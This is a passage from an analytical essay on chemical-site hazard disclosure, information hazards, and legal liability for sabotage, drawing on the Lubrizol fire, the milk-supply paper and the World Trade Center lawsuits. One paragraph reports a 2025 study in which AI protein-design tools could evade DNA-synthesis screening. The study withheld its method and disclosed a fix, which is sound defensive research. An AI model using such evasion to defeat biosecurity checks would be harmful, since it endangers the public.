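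The opposite complaint followed a fire on 26 September 2019, which started at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen and spread to a neighbouring warehouse. More than 9,000 tonnes of products burned, and black smoke drifted over the city and nearby farmland. Nobody died in the fire, but residents, farmers and local politicians wanted to know what they had breathed and what had fallen on the crops. The authorities published Lubrizol's list of products five days after the fire started.

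Checking a list of thousands of tonnes of mixed products takes time, so the anti-terrorism rules alone don't explain the delay. But the fire exposed a gap in those rules, which dealt mainly with what people could see beforehand. Residents needed the information most urgently once the smoke was overhead. In 2020 the government required operators of the most hazardous sites to keep an up-to-date inventory, with a plain-language summary for the public.

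Other countries could learn from this by restricting information such as a building's inventory before an emergency and making it public as soon as one starts. An inventory may help someone choose a target on an ordinary day, but it is of little use for that once the building is on fire.

### Does publication help attackers?

The Justice Department's conclusion was an inference, because EPA had never put the scenarios online and nobody could have used online copies to plan an attack. The department did have evidence that people wanted to cause releases. In a passage that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies later quoted, it wrote that individuals had tried to use releases "as makeshift WMD both domestically and abroad".

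The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* describes some of these cases. Most took place in war zones such as Croatia, but in the late 1990s criminals also tried to cause releases at an American propane store and a gas refinery. Only a few of the 353 known or suspected terrorist acts in the United States between 1980 and 2001 involved chemical sites.

After September 2001, many agencies took maps and images off their websites. *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined how much such material would help someone planning an attack. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey sponsored the study. The title of the announcement, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, gives the main finding. The researchers went through more than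 2,000 web pages and identified over 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and foreign suppliers, that offered similar information.

Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, took this to mean that the removals had been unnecessary and unproductive, a stronger conclusion than the study's. RAND's summary, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, mentions some useful and unique federal sources that agencies had already withdrawn. It also says the findings do not rule out that attackers could exploit public data.

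The study covered maps and similar data, so its findings don't necessarily apply to worst-case filings. But outsiders could also estimate the chemical hazard. In 1998, before any company had filed a plan, the campaign group US PIRG and the National Environmental Law Center used public data to calculate that more than 41 million Americans lived within range of a toxic cloud from a plant in their own zip code.

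RAND and the Justice Department can both be right. RAND asked whether an attacker could find the information elsewhere, and the department was concerned with how much work that would take. Suppose that estimating the population around one site takes an hour:

- to rank all 15,000 sites: 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work
- to rank 20 sites in one city: 20 hours, or half a week
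- to sort a finished national database: a few minutes

A ready-made list would save a lot of work for an attacker willing to strike anywhere, very little for one who has already chosen a city, and none for an insider. The security objection is therefore strongest against a searchable national table of casualty figures, and much weaker against telling people about the plant in their own neighbourhood.

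In 2024 EPA relied on studies of past incidents to argue that disclosure had not contributed to crime. One study found 84 intentional incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, but no terrorist attack on North American process plants since the 1970s. EPA went further and said that nobody had deliberately attacked any of the industries now in the program since the 1970s. That claim is hard to reconcile with the two attempts of the late 1990s (unless failed plots don't count) or with the official finding that the explosion at West began with arson.

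There is also a statistical reason not to read much into a quiet record. Suppose that serious attacks happen once in 20 years on average, and that publication would double the rate to once in 10. The chance of seeing no attack in a given decade would be:

- without publication: about 61%
- with publication: about 37%

A decade without an attack would be unsurprising whether access was open or restricted. The most sensitive figures have been kept in reading rooms since 1999, so the available record covers a period of limited access. Attacks were rare in that period, and supporters of either policy can cite this as evidence.

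### Does publication make people safer?

The evidence for disclosure also has gaps. EPA's finding in 2000 that disclosure would reduce accidents was a forecast. Sites have cut their chemical stocks since then, but they may have had other reasons, so the cuts don't confirm the forecast.

The studies that EPA has cited more recently bear on the question only indirectly. Two of them, which it used in 2017, suggested that information about local chemical stocks improves how property markets work and how communities allocate money for emergencies. House prices that reflect a hazard may be fairer to buyers without removing the hazard.

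A 2020 review by Holly Carter, John Drury and Richard Amlôt examined how to engage the public with information before a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident. EPA cites it for the claim that such information leaves communities better prepared. In a 2025 update, still a preprint, Boyce and colleagues found that any education beforehand improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training worked better. This is fairly good evidence for teaching people what to do when the siren sounds, but weaker evidence for publishing a radius and a headcount, since people can learn to go indoors and close the windows without seeing either. People may also not act as they intended in a real emergency.

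The explosion at West is a stronger argument than any of these studies for showing the scenario to the fire service, but it does not necessarily justify showing it to the public.

There is no comparison of accident rates at similar sites with and without public disclosure. The American rules might have allowed one, but no version of the duty to answer requests lasted long enough to apply. There is also no good measure of the harm secrecy does. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2006 that restricting information might be the cheapest way to reduce the terrorist threat, but would make owners less accountable. The savings would appear in a budget, but if neglected equipment went unnoticed for longer, the resulting harm would be very hard to trace to the restriction.

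EPA demands more evidence for safety requirements than for limits on public access. It proposes to repeal several safety requirements because it lacks specific data showing that they reduce accidents, yet it would limit the website's search without data showing that the current search leads to crime. With so little evidence on either question, it makes sense to release information that residents can clearly use and withhold information that mainly helps an attacker compare sites or defeat their protections.

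### A worked decision

A hypothetical cold-storage warehouse on the edge of a town keeps ammonia in two vessels of 15 tonnes each. The official worst case assumes that only one vessel leaks, and 48,000 people live within the area the gas could reach. The company's sabotage study found that one person could make both vessels leak, and that the gas would then reach another 20,000 people.

For each item in its files, the company asks:

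1. Who could use this to protect themselves or other people?
2. Could an attacker easily find it out anyway?
3. Would it help somebody to choose this site, or to carry out an attack?
4. Would a less precise version serve the same readers?

Its answers lead to the following tiers:

| Item | Who may see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the chemical, its smell and its effects | Everyone | Residents need it, and the delivery lorries give it away |
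| What to do when the siren sounds | Everyone | It works only if everybody knows |
| Accident history | Everyone | Neighbours can judge how well the company runs the site |
| Whether a given address is within range | Everyone, one address at a time | It answers the resident's question without providing a national list |
| Number of people affected | A broad band for everyone; the exact figure for planners | Planners have to arrange shelters and transport |
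| Quantity | A broad band for nearby residents; exact amounts and positions for the fire service | Crews need to know what they are approaching |
| Types of safeguard | Nearby residents, on request | They can ask whether the detectors and the siren work |
| What each safeguard relies on | The regulator | An inspector can check it, and an attacker could exploit it |
| Weak points in the sabotage study | Company staff who must fix them, and security inspectors on site | Nobody else needs them |

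The population band hides this site quite well. In GAO's 2003 figures, about 2,300 sites had between 10,000 and 100,000 people within range, so an attacker who knows the band still has that many candidates. A band would not work for a site with more than a million people in range, because only 123 sites were in that group. Such a site might do better to give the public no figure and rely on the address check.

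The second vessel is the hardest item to decide on. If the address check covers only the official scenario, 20,000 people will get a reassuring answer that the company knows is incomplete. The company should base the check on the larger distance and describe the result as how far the largest release it has considered could reach. Residents don't need to know which event the figure is based on.

Before publishing, somebody should read all the public items together. Each may look harmless alone, but a reader can work out the withheld distance from a chemical name and an exact quantity, which is why the public gets no exact quantity. The company should also check who the planners are. An American planning committee can include journalists, so a document sent to all its members may not stay private. The company could give the exact positions of the vessels to the fire service alone.

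In the United States, the law would limit these choices. Officials could not post the official worst-case figures, but the company could publish its own. The company would also have to check whether another law already protects its sabotage study.

Finally, the company prepares a plain-language list of everything in the building and agrees with the fire service that either of them may release it. If the warehouse catches fire, the crews get the list at once and the public gets it within the hour.

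## Describing an attack scenario without helping an attacker

The cold-storage warehouse has decided who may read each document, but someone still has to write the public ones. A few details can determine whether a description helps residents or an attacker.

An information hazard, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011), is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He separates several ways this can happen, and three of them matter most for a dangerous site:

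- a data hazard comes from specific details, such as a wiring diagram or a guard rota
- an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help
- an attention hazard comes from pointing out the most promising of many facts that are already public

Attention hazards are the easiest to overlook, because people often defend a publication by saying that everything in it is already on the internet. Bostrom replies that an attacker must search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and that discussing the most effective ones shortens the search. But he warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an attacker may conclude that the secret is worth having.

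Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the information does more good than harm, so he does not recommend secrecy in general. He catalogues the hazards without trying to measure how common the harms are, so his paper helps a writer notice a hazard but not judge how large it is.

### A test for each detail

For a text that anyone may read, the writer can reduce the warehouse's four questions to three, and ask them about each detail:

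| Do readers need it to protect themselves or to judge the operator? | Does it add to what an attacker can easily find? | Can the writer make the same point without it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Leave it out |
| Yes | No | Either | Publish it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Publish a less precise version |
| Yes | Yes | No | Give it to someone who can act for residents, such as an inspector, unless publishing it would clearly protect more people than it endangers |

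A fact helps an attacker if it saves them a lot of work, even if a patient person could have found it in a library.

An operator can generally say what could happen, how many people it could hurt, what the company is doing about it and what residents should do. It should withhold the methods an attacker could use, the weak points, the best time to strike and the state of particular defences. Residents lose little without these details, because they would take the same precautions, such as closing their windows, whichever valve an attacker opened.

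Research on copycat crime gives some support for describing an attack's possible harm but not its method. In a chapter of National Academies Press' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association quotes a summary of work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that copying influences how criminals commit crimes more than whether they want to commit them. If that also holds for sabotage, hiding the method should help more than hiding the possible harm. However, Surette's typical copycat was a career thief, and the same summary says that nobody knows how media coverage and copycat crime are related.

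### Details on the line

Residents can use a population figure to judge how serious the hazard is, but an attacker can also use it to rank targets. The broad range that the warehouse publishes is acceptable, because a town council doesn't need the exact number to decide whether to press for smaller tanks.

Maps could also help an attacker. In *Worst Case Scenarios*, Sandman describes a client that put its accident scenarios on the local public library's computers. Visitors could view maps with estimates of deaths and injuries, and see which events they would probably survive. Sandman worried that the company was going too far, but people who tried the maps seemed to find them comforting. A version that covered sabotage would be riskier, because an attacker could compare attacks to find the deadliest. Showing a single map of the largest release, without naming a cause, would keep most of the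 benefit.

Faults that have not yet been repaired are harder to disclose safely. People living near the Bhopal plant had good reason to want to know that its safety systems were out of use. But if an operator announces that a gas detector will not work until Thursday, an attacker can use that information to time an attack. The operator can tell the inspector and the fire service at once, and tell residents immediately about anything that changes what they should do, such as a siren that won't sound. It can publish the rest after the repair or by a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. Without the deadline, a company could keep a fault secret for years by not repairing it.

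Even a recommendation can reveal a weakness, since a call for better locks implies that some locks are bad. It usually helps to state the standard every site should meet without listing the sites that fail it.

### The milk-supply paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what could happen if a terrorist poisoned part of the American milk supply. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences planned to publish their paper in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal not to publish it and called it a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. In his letter, which HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes, he objected to its detail about vulnerable points and quantities of poison.

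The request came late. Wein said that he had discussed the work the previous autumn with officials from Simonson's department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, and with the dairy industry. He then sent the paper to a health official who had asked for it, heard nothing, and assumed there was no problem. On 30 May, while the paper was on hold, the New York Times printed an opinion piece by Wein about the same threat. By then the general idea was public, and only the details remained in dispute.

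Academy and government officials met to discuss the paper, and the journal put it online on 28 June. It made no substantive changes, as Check reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005). The Academy's president defended the decision in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). CBS News reported his main reasons:

- a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about the amount of poison to use, and could already find anything else important on the internet
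- the paper could help people who were working on defences
- many of the government's guidelines for protecting food were voluntary, so the public and the states could help to get every company to follow them

The department still disagreed. Its spokesman said the consequences could be dire and that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them.

Alberts's third reason is a good reason to publish the warning but a weaker reason to publish the details, because a state official could press dairies to follow the guidelines without seeing a model of the attack. His first reason addresses data hazards but not attention hazards. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers worldwide that covered the story, though the government's objection must have attracted some of that coverage.

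Scientists needed more detail than state officials did, because they could not check the model without its assumptions. Two critics made good use of them. In a rejoinder on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith wrote that the paper was not a road map at all, but a mathematical model resting on a thin account of what terrorists can do. They argued that three of its main assumptions were each uncertain by a factor of about a thousand:

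- combined uncertainty: 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000

By that calculation, the true harm could be as little as one billionth of the estimate. This is an extreme case, since all three assumptions would have to be wrong by the full amount and in the same direction. But it shows that a precise casualty figure could frighten readers while giving them little information. The New York Times turned down a reply from the two critics, saying it did not print rebuttals on its opinion pages.

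Detlefsen, by contrast, wanted scientists and security officials to vet sensitive papers before publication, under a scheme proposed by Brian Gorman. The two groups would try to agree on what to restrict, and the scientists could ask for a hearing if the government wanted to classify a paper without agreement. This would be fairer than a letter from an official a few days before publication. It would also cause delay, and the reviewers might restrict too much, because people would blame them for an attack but seldom for restricting a paper.

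Detlefsen also said that the paper was wrong about how milk is processed, but he conceded that the studies contradicting it were not publicly available. The Academy learned about recent improvements in processing only when it met officials to discuss the delay, and Wein accepted that his estimates might need to come down, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Secrecy about the defences may therefore have made the published threat look worse than it was. The industry could have avoided some of this by announcing that it had improved its processing, without saying how.

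### A partial publication in 2025

The journal had treated the milk paper as something to print whole or not at all. In October 2025, *Science* took a middle course with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues. Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch dangerous requests. The researchers found that artificial intelligence could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them, and they worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing.

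The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the researchers withheld some of the data and code because others could use them to evade the screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, reviews scientists' requests for the withheld material. Readers therefore know what is missing, why, and whom to ask. However, a scientist who doubts the results needs permission to check them fully.

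### How to word it, and the evidence for the advice

Most of Sandman's guidelines on worst cases also suit deliberate ones. He tells companies never to use "unlikely" or "awful" without the other, because most people find it hard to keep both in mind. He also advises against euphemism, because listeners may miss the point entirely. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, engineers on the telephone spoke of a "humongous amount of core damage", but officials told the press the same thing in such technical language that no reporter understood it. Sandman (2003) adds in *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* that the plant's owner announced the plant was "cooling according to design". The owner defended the statement by saying that designers expect a reactor to cool even after serious mistakes.

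He also wants companies to admit uncertainty, including disagreements among their own experts. Sounding less confident than they are would be as bad as sounding too confident, though he thinks experts rarely understate their confidence in a crisis.

Much of this advice comes from one consultant's experience. In the most relevant study, by the National Institute for Chemical Studies, neighbours became calmer once plants had told them about emergency plans. Sandman doesn't give the study's title or say how many people took part, how the researchers measured fear, or whether they used a comparison group. The neighbours may have felt better because they had something to do, rather than because they had heard the worst case. Nothing in his account suggests that the study covered sabotage. The study is little more than a reason to doubt that candour causes panic.

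Fischhoff draws on a larger body of research. He advises giving risks as numbers, because "likely" means different things to different people, and even to the same person at different times. People also underestimate how small risks add up. If an accident has one chance in 1,000 of happening each year, then over 30 years:

- chance of at least one accident: 1 − 0.999³⁰ = about 3%

He warns experts not to belittle a fear by comparing it with smoking or road deaths, and advises them to test every message on real readers. After more than 25 years of such research, the test results still surprised him and his colleagues.

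One of his experiments suggests a further risk in describing attackers. In November 2001, his team prompted 973 Americans to feel anger, fear or sadness about terrorism and asked them how likely various bad events were. Those prompted to feel anger were more optimistic. A statement that dwells on a saboteur's wickedness might therefore lead people to take the danger less seriously, though the experiment did not test such statements.

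Fischhoff and Sandman disagree about persuasion. Sandman recommends calming people by dwelling on how terrible the event would be, though he tells readers not to do this if they find it too manipulative. Fischhoff thinks experts can inform people or try to persuade them, but will confuse them if they mix the two. Fischhoff's position seems safer for a company that is also asking people to accept that it has withheld information. The company can state both facts and let readers decide which matters more.

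Sandman's view of withholding information has changed. His 1999 handout advises "Don't keep secrets" and warns that whatever a company withholds will become the symbol of its untrustworthiness. By 2002 he accepted that fear of helping terrorists could sometimes justify silence, and his 2004 column makes an exception for security. The two positions are closer than they look, because his 1999 example was a map showing where people would die. Such a map describes the harm and not the method, so it could usually be made public even with the security exception. His warning about distrust still applies when there is a good reason for secrecy, but the company can limit the damage by saying openly what kind of information it has left out, why, and who has seen it. It should name a broad category, such as security arrangements, because a more exact label could draw attention to a weak point.

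### Three statements about one plant

Suppose a plant stores chlorine near a town called Eastfield. The first draft of its public statement reads: "Safety is our highest priority. We comply with all applicable regulations and have robust measures in place. For security reasons we cannot comment on hypothetical scenarios." All of this may be true, but a resident wouldn't learn what the plant stores, whether it could hurt anyone, or what to do if it did.

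An annoyed manager then writes a second draft that leaves nothing out. It includes details that residents could hardly use, such as how an employee could cause a release, which safeguard matters most, when the fewest people are on duty and which alarm is waiting for repair.

A sound version might read:

> Our plant stores chlorine, a poisonous gas. The largest release we have considered could kill people in Eastfield and injure many more. Over 10,000 people live within its reach. An accident or a deliberate act, including one by our own staff, could cause it. Our engineers put the chance of an accident this large at about 1 in 10,000 each year, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. We have no reliable figure for the chance of a deliberate release. By next June we will halve the amount of chlorine we keep, which will make the worst release smaller, whatever the cause.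 If you hear the siren, go indoors, close the doors and windows, turn off any fans, and stay inside until the all-clear. The schools will keep children indoors and message parents. We have left out how someone could cause a release and how our security works, because those details could help an attacker. The fire service has what it needs to respond. The safety inspector has read our full study of sabotage and can order changes. We will answer questions at the town hall on 4 March.

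The promise to halve the stock by June passes the test, even though it includes a date. Residents need the date to hold the company to its word, and knowing it doesn't help an attacker learn about the defences. The sentence about schools follows another suggestion in Sandman's 1999 handout, not to ask the impossible. His example of an impossible request is telling parents not to collect their children, so the statement instead describes what the school will do.

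The statement works only if it is true. If no inspector has read the study, the company should say so, and preferably find one to read it.

### When secrecy protects a reputation

Sandman's 2003 chapter lists the reasons organisations give for withholding information. The information might help terrorists, cause panic, be used by critics, anger politicians or damage the organisation's reputation. He thinks each reason is sometimes valid. But an organisation worried about its critics can easily say it is worried about terrorists, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

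Some signs should make a reader suspicious:

- the missing fact would embarrass the company but be useless to an attacker, such as a fine it paid three years ago
- the company talks freely about its security when the news is good
- it first gave a different reason for refusing, and mentioned security only when that reason failed
- it withholds a whole report because of a few sensitive lines
- nobody outside the company has read the material, and there is no date for looking at the decision again

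None of these proves bad faith. Detlefsen, for example, counted needlessly frightening customers as a harm of disclosure, and lost sales can ruin a blameless farmer. But protecting sales is a commercial reason for withholding information, and a company that relies on it should say so.

Officials can have mixed motives too. The milk paper criticised voluntary guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department that wanted the paper withheld. The department had a reasonable security concern and may not have been protecting itself, but this conflict of interest made it a poor choice to have the final say. The journal was also a poor choice, because it had an interest in publishing the paper.

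Sandman suggests keeping a log of every decision to be less than candid, with the reasons and any objections. The organisation, and perhaps outsiders, could review it later. He would leave out the occasional decision that is too sensitive to record, but those are the decisions that most need checking. It would be better to record them in sealed entries that an outside reviewer can open.

The reviewer needs access to the full material and should have nothing to lose from its release. A safety inspector with security clearance is the obvious choice, unless the material shows that inspectors missed something. A judge can read a document in private and decide how much the public may see, but only after someone goes to court. The fire service can say whether it has what it needs to respond, though it may not be able to judge the rest. For an ordinary plant, an inspector and a fire officer who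 read the full study separately would probably catch most abuses, as long as either can tell the public that the company has withheld too much.

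## Who is responsible when someone else intends the harm

Sandman's view that a company is as responsible for preventing sabotage as for preventing accidents contains three separate claims:

- duty: the company should take precautions against sabotage
- blame: if it takes none and somebody gets hurt, it has done wrong
- liability: it should then pay for the harm

Fault and the duty to compensate victims do not always go together. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set up a fund that paid victims from public money without requiring proof that anyone had been negligent, and without anybody accepting blame. A public body can also be at fault and owe nothing, because the law protects it from having to pay.

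The attacker's guilt doesn't cancel other people's duty to take precautions, which exists before there is any attacker. A bank guard who goes home early has neglected the job even if no robbers come that night. Similarly, if a saboteur did add the water at Bhopal, the managers were still responsible for the idle safety systems.

An attacker's blame does not reduce the blame a company deserves for its own carelessness. In 2003 a spokesman for the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which had built the World Trade Center, said that responsibility for the September 11 attacks rested with the murderers (Los Angeles Times, 2003). They were certainly responsible, but that doesn't settle whether someone else was careless too. If two guards each forget to lock the same gate, neither is less careless because the other also forgot. Only the shares of damages have to add up to 100%, because victims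 shouldn't collect more than they lost.

### From duty to liability

Suppose a stranger walks through an unlocked gate at a chemical plant and opens a valve, and the gas injures a neighbour. In an American court, a neighbour who sues the company for negligence has to get through roughly four steps:

1. Duty: the law required the company to take care to protect people like this neighbour.
2. Foreseeability: a sensible company would have realised that an intruder might do something like this.
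3. Breach: leaving the gate unlocked was unreasonable, given the danger and the cost of a lock.
4. Causation: a locked gate would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, and the intruder's crime did not break the chain between the company's carelessness and the injury.

Judges usually decide whether the defendant had a duty, and juries usually decide the rest. Foreseeability comes up at nearly every step, so two courts can reach the same answer by analyzing different elements of the claim.

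The usual starting point for crimes is the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Three of its sections matter here:

- Section 302B says that carelessness can include exposing people to an unreasonable risk of somebody else's crime. A comment adds that people normally have much less reason to expect a crime than to expect carelessness.
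- Section 448 says that a crime normally relieves the person whose negligence gave the criminal an opportunity. The exception is a person who knew, or should have realised, that someone was likely to take it.
- Section 449 says that if the likelihood of the crime is what made the conduct negligent, the crime doesn't end the liability.

Under Section 449, a company that left its gate open can't avoid liability by blaming an intruder, because people lock gates to keep intruders out.

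Courts have applied the same reasoning to insiders. A New York police officer shot and seriously wounded his wife, who sued the city for failing to identify officers unfit to carry guns. In 1982 a federal appeals court held that his crime didn't break the chain of causation between the city's failure and her injuries, because the city should have foreseen that kind of harm.

The harm also has to be the kind that the precaution was meant to prevent. In another New York case, petrol station attendants let a customer leave his engine running, and the car rolled into somebody. The injured person lost because the attendants' duty to have engines switched off was meant to prevent fires and explosions.

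### The September 11 lawsuits

After the September 11 attacks, about 70 injured people and representatives of the dead chose to sue instead of using the public fund. Ten organisations with damaged property also sued. The defendants were airlines, airport security companies, the owners and operators of the World Trade Center, and Boeing. Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let most of the claims go ahead (*In Re September 11 Litigation*, 2003).

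The airlines accepted that they owed a duty to passengers and crew but denied owing one to people on the ground. Judge Hellerstein weighed what people could reasonably expect, how many claims there might be, whether liability would be unlimited, who could best prevent the harm, and whether the duty would be new. The airlines and their security contractors controlled who boarded and what they carried. The screening that protected passengers would also have protected people on the ground, so extending the duty to them required little extra work.

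The airlines also argued that nobody had used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building before. Hellerstein replied that the exact method did not have to be predictable. It was enough that the airlines could foresee a crash killing people on the ground if hijackers took control, even if they couldn't foresee where.

Victims sued the owners of the World Trade Center towers over fireproofing, escape routes and evacuation plans. The owners said they had no duty to guard against "crimes unprecedented in human history", but a landlord must take reasonable precautions against fire even when a criminal starts it. The victims therefore had to show only that the owners could foresee a serious fire and terrorists' interest in the buildings. EPA's worst-case calculation is similar in that it doesn't depend on what caused the release. A plant's neighbours could likewise sue over a missing siren without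 showing that the company should have predicted a particular saboteur.

Hellerstein was deciding only whether the cases could continue. He assumed that the victims' allegations were true and expressly did not rule on whether the airlines had behaved reasonably, so the decision is not a finding that they were negligent.

Judge Hellerstein also limited liability in later rulings. In January 2009 he dismissed some property claims, including one based on the theory that American Airlines, whose Flight 11 hit the first tower, could have prevented the attack on the second. Sebok (2009), in *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation*, praised that decision but thought it would have little practical effect. In *Order and Opinion Granting United's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Hellerstein then held that United Airlines owed no duty over Flight 11, even though debris from the first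 tower had set fire to the building known as Tower 7. According to Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*, he was concerned about unfairness and potentially limitless liability.

The companies that leased the towers had a separate case over airport screening. In July 2013, a trial on fault was still possible, but only if the judge first decided that the lessees were entitled to more money (MPR News, *Judge to mull if airlines owe WTC owners over 9/11*, 2013). He dismissed the case instead, and the lessees appealed to the Second Circuit. The litigation therefore clarified a good deal about who owed a duty but very little about what a careful airline would have done.

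### The 1993 World Trade Center bombing

The litigation over the earlier attack on the World Trade Center did reach a verdict. On 26 February 1993 terrorists left a van bomb on a ramp in the underground car park. The explosion killed six people, four of them Port Authority employees, and injured hundreds. 648 people sued the Port Authority, saying it had neglected security in the car park.

They had unusually good documents, because the Port Authority had spent years studying the danger:

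- In 1984 its executive director reported that Scotland Yard was "appalled" at public parking directly under the towers. An internal police report the same year said that the car parks were highly susceptible to car bombs.
- In July 1985 an outside consultant called a bombing attempt "probable" and urged the Port Authority to act.
- In November 1985 its own planning office described a car bomb in the public parking area. It recommended ending public parking there or, failing that, measures such as guards at the entrances and random searches.
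- In 1986 another consultant described a similar attack.

The Port Authority kept the World Trade Center's public parking open, partly because closing it would have been inconvenient and reduced revenue. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority negligent and assigned it 68% of the fault and the terrorists 32%. Figueroa (2007) refused the Port Authority's request to set the verdict aside in *In re World Trade Center Bombing Litigation*.

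Many people will find it absurd that a landlord could be twice as guilty as the bombers. But as Judge Ciparick later wrote, the jury's task "was not to assign moral blame". The percentages divided legal fault, and even then they didn't settle who would pay what. Because the Port Authority's share was above 50%, it owed all of the victims' non-economic damages, according to the New York Personal Injury Law Blog's *Port Authority Liability Upheld in 1993 World Trade Center Bombing* (2008). For a victim awarded $1 million for pain and suffering, that would mean:

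- the Port Authority's own share: 68% × $1,000,000 = $680,000
- the terrorists' share, which the Port Authority would also have to cover: 32% × $1,000,000 = $320,000

The Port Authority appealed, arguing among other things that nothing comparable had happened at the site before. Lippman (2008), in *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.*, answered for a unanimous court that what counts is "notice, not history". The attack "had actually been foreseen", because the Port Authority's own advisers had described it. He added that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence a landlord should need that it is likely before taking precautions, at least where those precautions are fairly cheap.

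This is sensible because a precaution can be worth its cost even when an attack is unlikely, as with the $1 million barrier in the earlier example. A landlord who took precautions only once an attack was more likely than not would act far too late. Juries weigh the same factors, though they don't have to do the calculation.

Sebok (2008) estimated in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade* that the decision exposed the Port Authority to payments of up to $100 million to 55 victims. New York's highest court then reversed it, four to three. Writing for the majority in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig*, Jones (2011) held that the Port Authority was immune. It had its own police force, worked with the FBI, and had decided after study to concentrate its limited security resources on the crowded concourse and plaza. The majority considered this work to be police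 protection, which is a government function, and New York law doesn't let juries second-guess how an agency uses its discretion in performing one.

Jones also worried that other agencies might prefer not to study a threat if studying it could make them liable.

The three dissenting judges thought the Port Authority had acted as the landlord of a commercial car park. Its civilian managers had made the decisions, and any private landlord might provide barriers and staffed ticket booths. The dissent seems stronger on this point, because a private owner with the same car park would have faced the same choice. However, the majority was right that some of the complaints, such as the lack of an adequate security plan, are hard to separate from policing.

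The majority decided only that the Port Authority didn't have to pay. It didn't find that the car park was reasonably safe, or rule on whether a private company would have been liable on the same facts. The 68% verdict was overturned, so it can't serve as a precedent for making private companies pay either.

### Fertiliser makers and a stolen cup of acid

Bombers used fertiliser products to attack the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Victims of the second attack sued the manufacturer, ICI. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), ICI argued before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma that the mere potential for misuse doesn't make a crime reasonably foreseeable. The court found that ICI owed the victims no duty. In 1998 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that ICI was not liable, but because the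 bombers' crime broke the chain of causation.

In the New York fertiliser case, the Port Authority sued the makers for ignoring a foreseeable bombing, while its own tenants and visitors were blaming it for the same thing. It claimed that the makers knew terrorists had used such products before and should have made them impossible to detonate. It also cited an accident at Texas City, where ammonium nitrate exploded and killed 468 people, according to *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*. In 1999 the Third Circuit held that the makers had no duty, because the terrorists had substantially altered the products after these left the makers' control.

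The court also said that the products were not dangerous in themselves. That looks doubtful, since a fire was enough to cause the explosion at West. The court's reasoning about control is more persuasive. A manufacturer whose product passes through dealers to thousands of farms can't check what each buyer does with it, though it might still be able to sell a safer version. A dealer who sees a customer behaving strangely has more control over that sale. The same distinction could matter for AI developers, depending on how much control they keep over their systems.

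A third case involves a setting more like an ordinary chemical plant. In 1984 a laboratory technician at a factory run by Kelco, part of the drug company Merck, stole a cupful of sulphuric acid from an unlocked cabinet, drove to a relative's home and threw it in the relative's face. A jury awarded the injured woman $450,000 and her husband $35,000, but the Tenth Circuit overturned the award in *Henry v. Merck and Company, Inc* (Ebel, 1989). The victim had no connection with Kelco. The technician had been a model employee, acid was easy to buy elsewhere, and there was no evidence that people commonly stole it or used it as a weapon.

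Ebel relied partly on a Nebraska ruling about a laboratory worker who stole poison and killed people with it. The judges there asked whether an office should be liable if a secretary stabbed someone with its scissors. If so, they said, every employer would become an insurer to the general public.

This argument is good for scissors but weaker for a tank that could poison a town, because the danger comes from the quantity stored there, which no employee could buy in a shop. The neighbours are also an obvious group to protect, whereas Kelco had never heard of its victim. A company with a large tank shouldn't rely much on having model employees, since one in five saboteurs in the study by Keeney and colleagues had attracted no concern beforehand. A court could reasonably find a duty in such a case, but none of these rulings establishes one.

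| Ruling | Who was sued | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 claims, 2003 | Airlines, security companies, building owners, Boeing | They owed a duty, so most claims could proceed | They were well placed to reduce a foreseeable danger |
| 1993 bombing, verdict of 2005 and appeal of 2008 | Port Authority | Negligent, with 68% of the fault | It had repeated and specific warnings |
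| 1993 bombing, final appeal of 2011 | Port Authority | Immune | Its security planning counted as police work |
| Oklahoma City fertiliser, 1996 and 1998 | Manufacturer | Not liable | No duty, then a break in causation |
| World Trade Center fertiliser, 1999 | Makers and distributors | Not liable | Terrorists altered products outside the makers' control |
| Stolen acid, 1989 | Chemical plant | Not liable | A trusted employee's attack was not foreseeable |

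### Oil spills and hazardous waste

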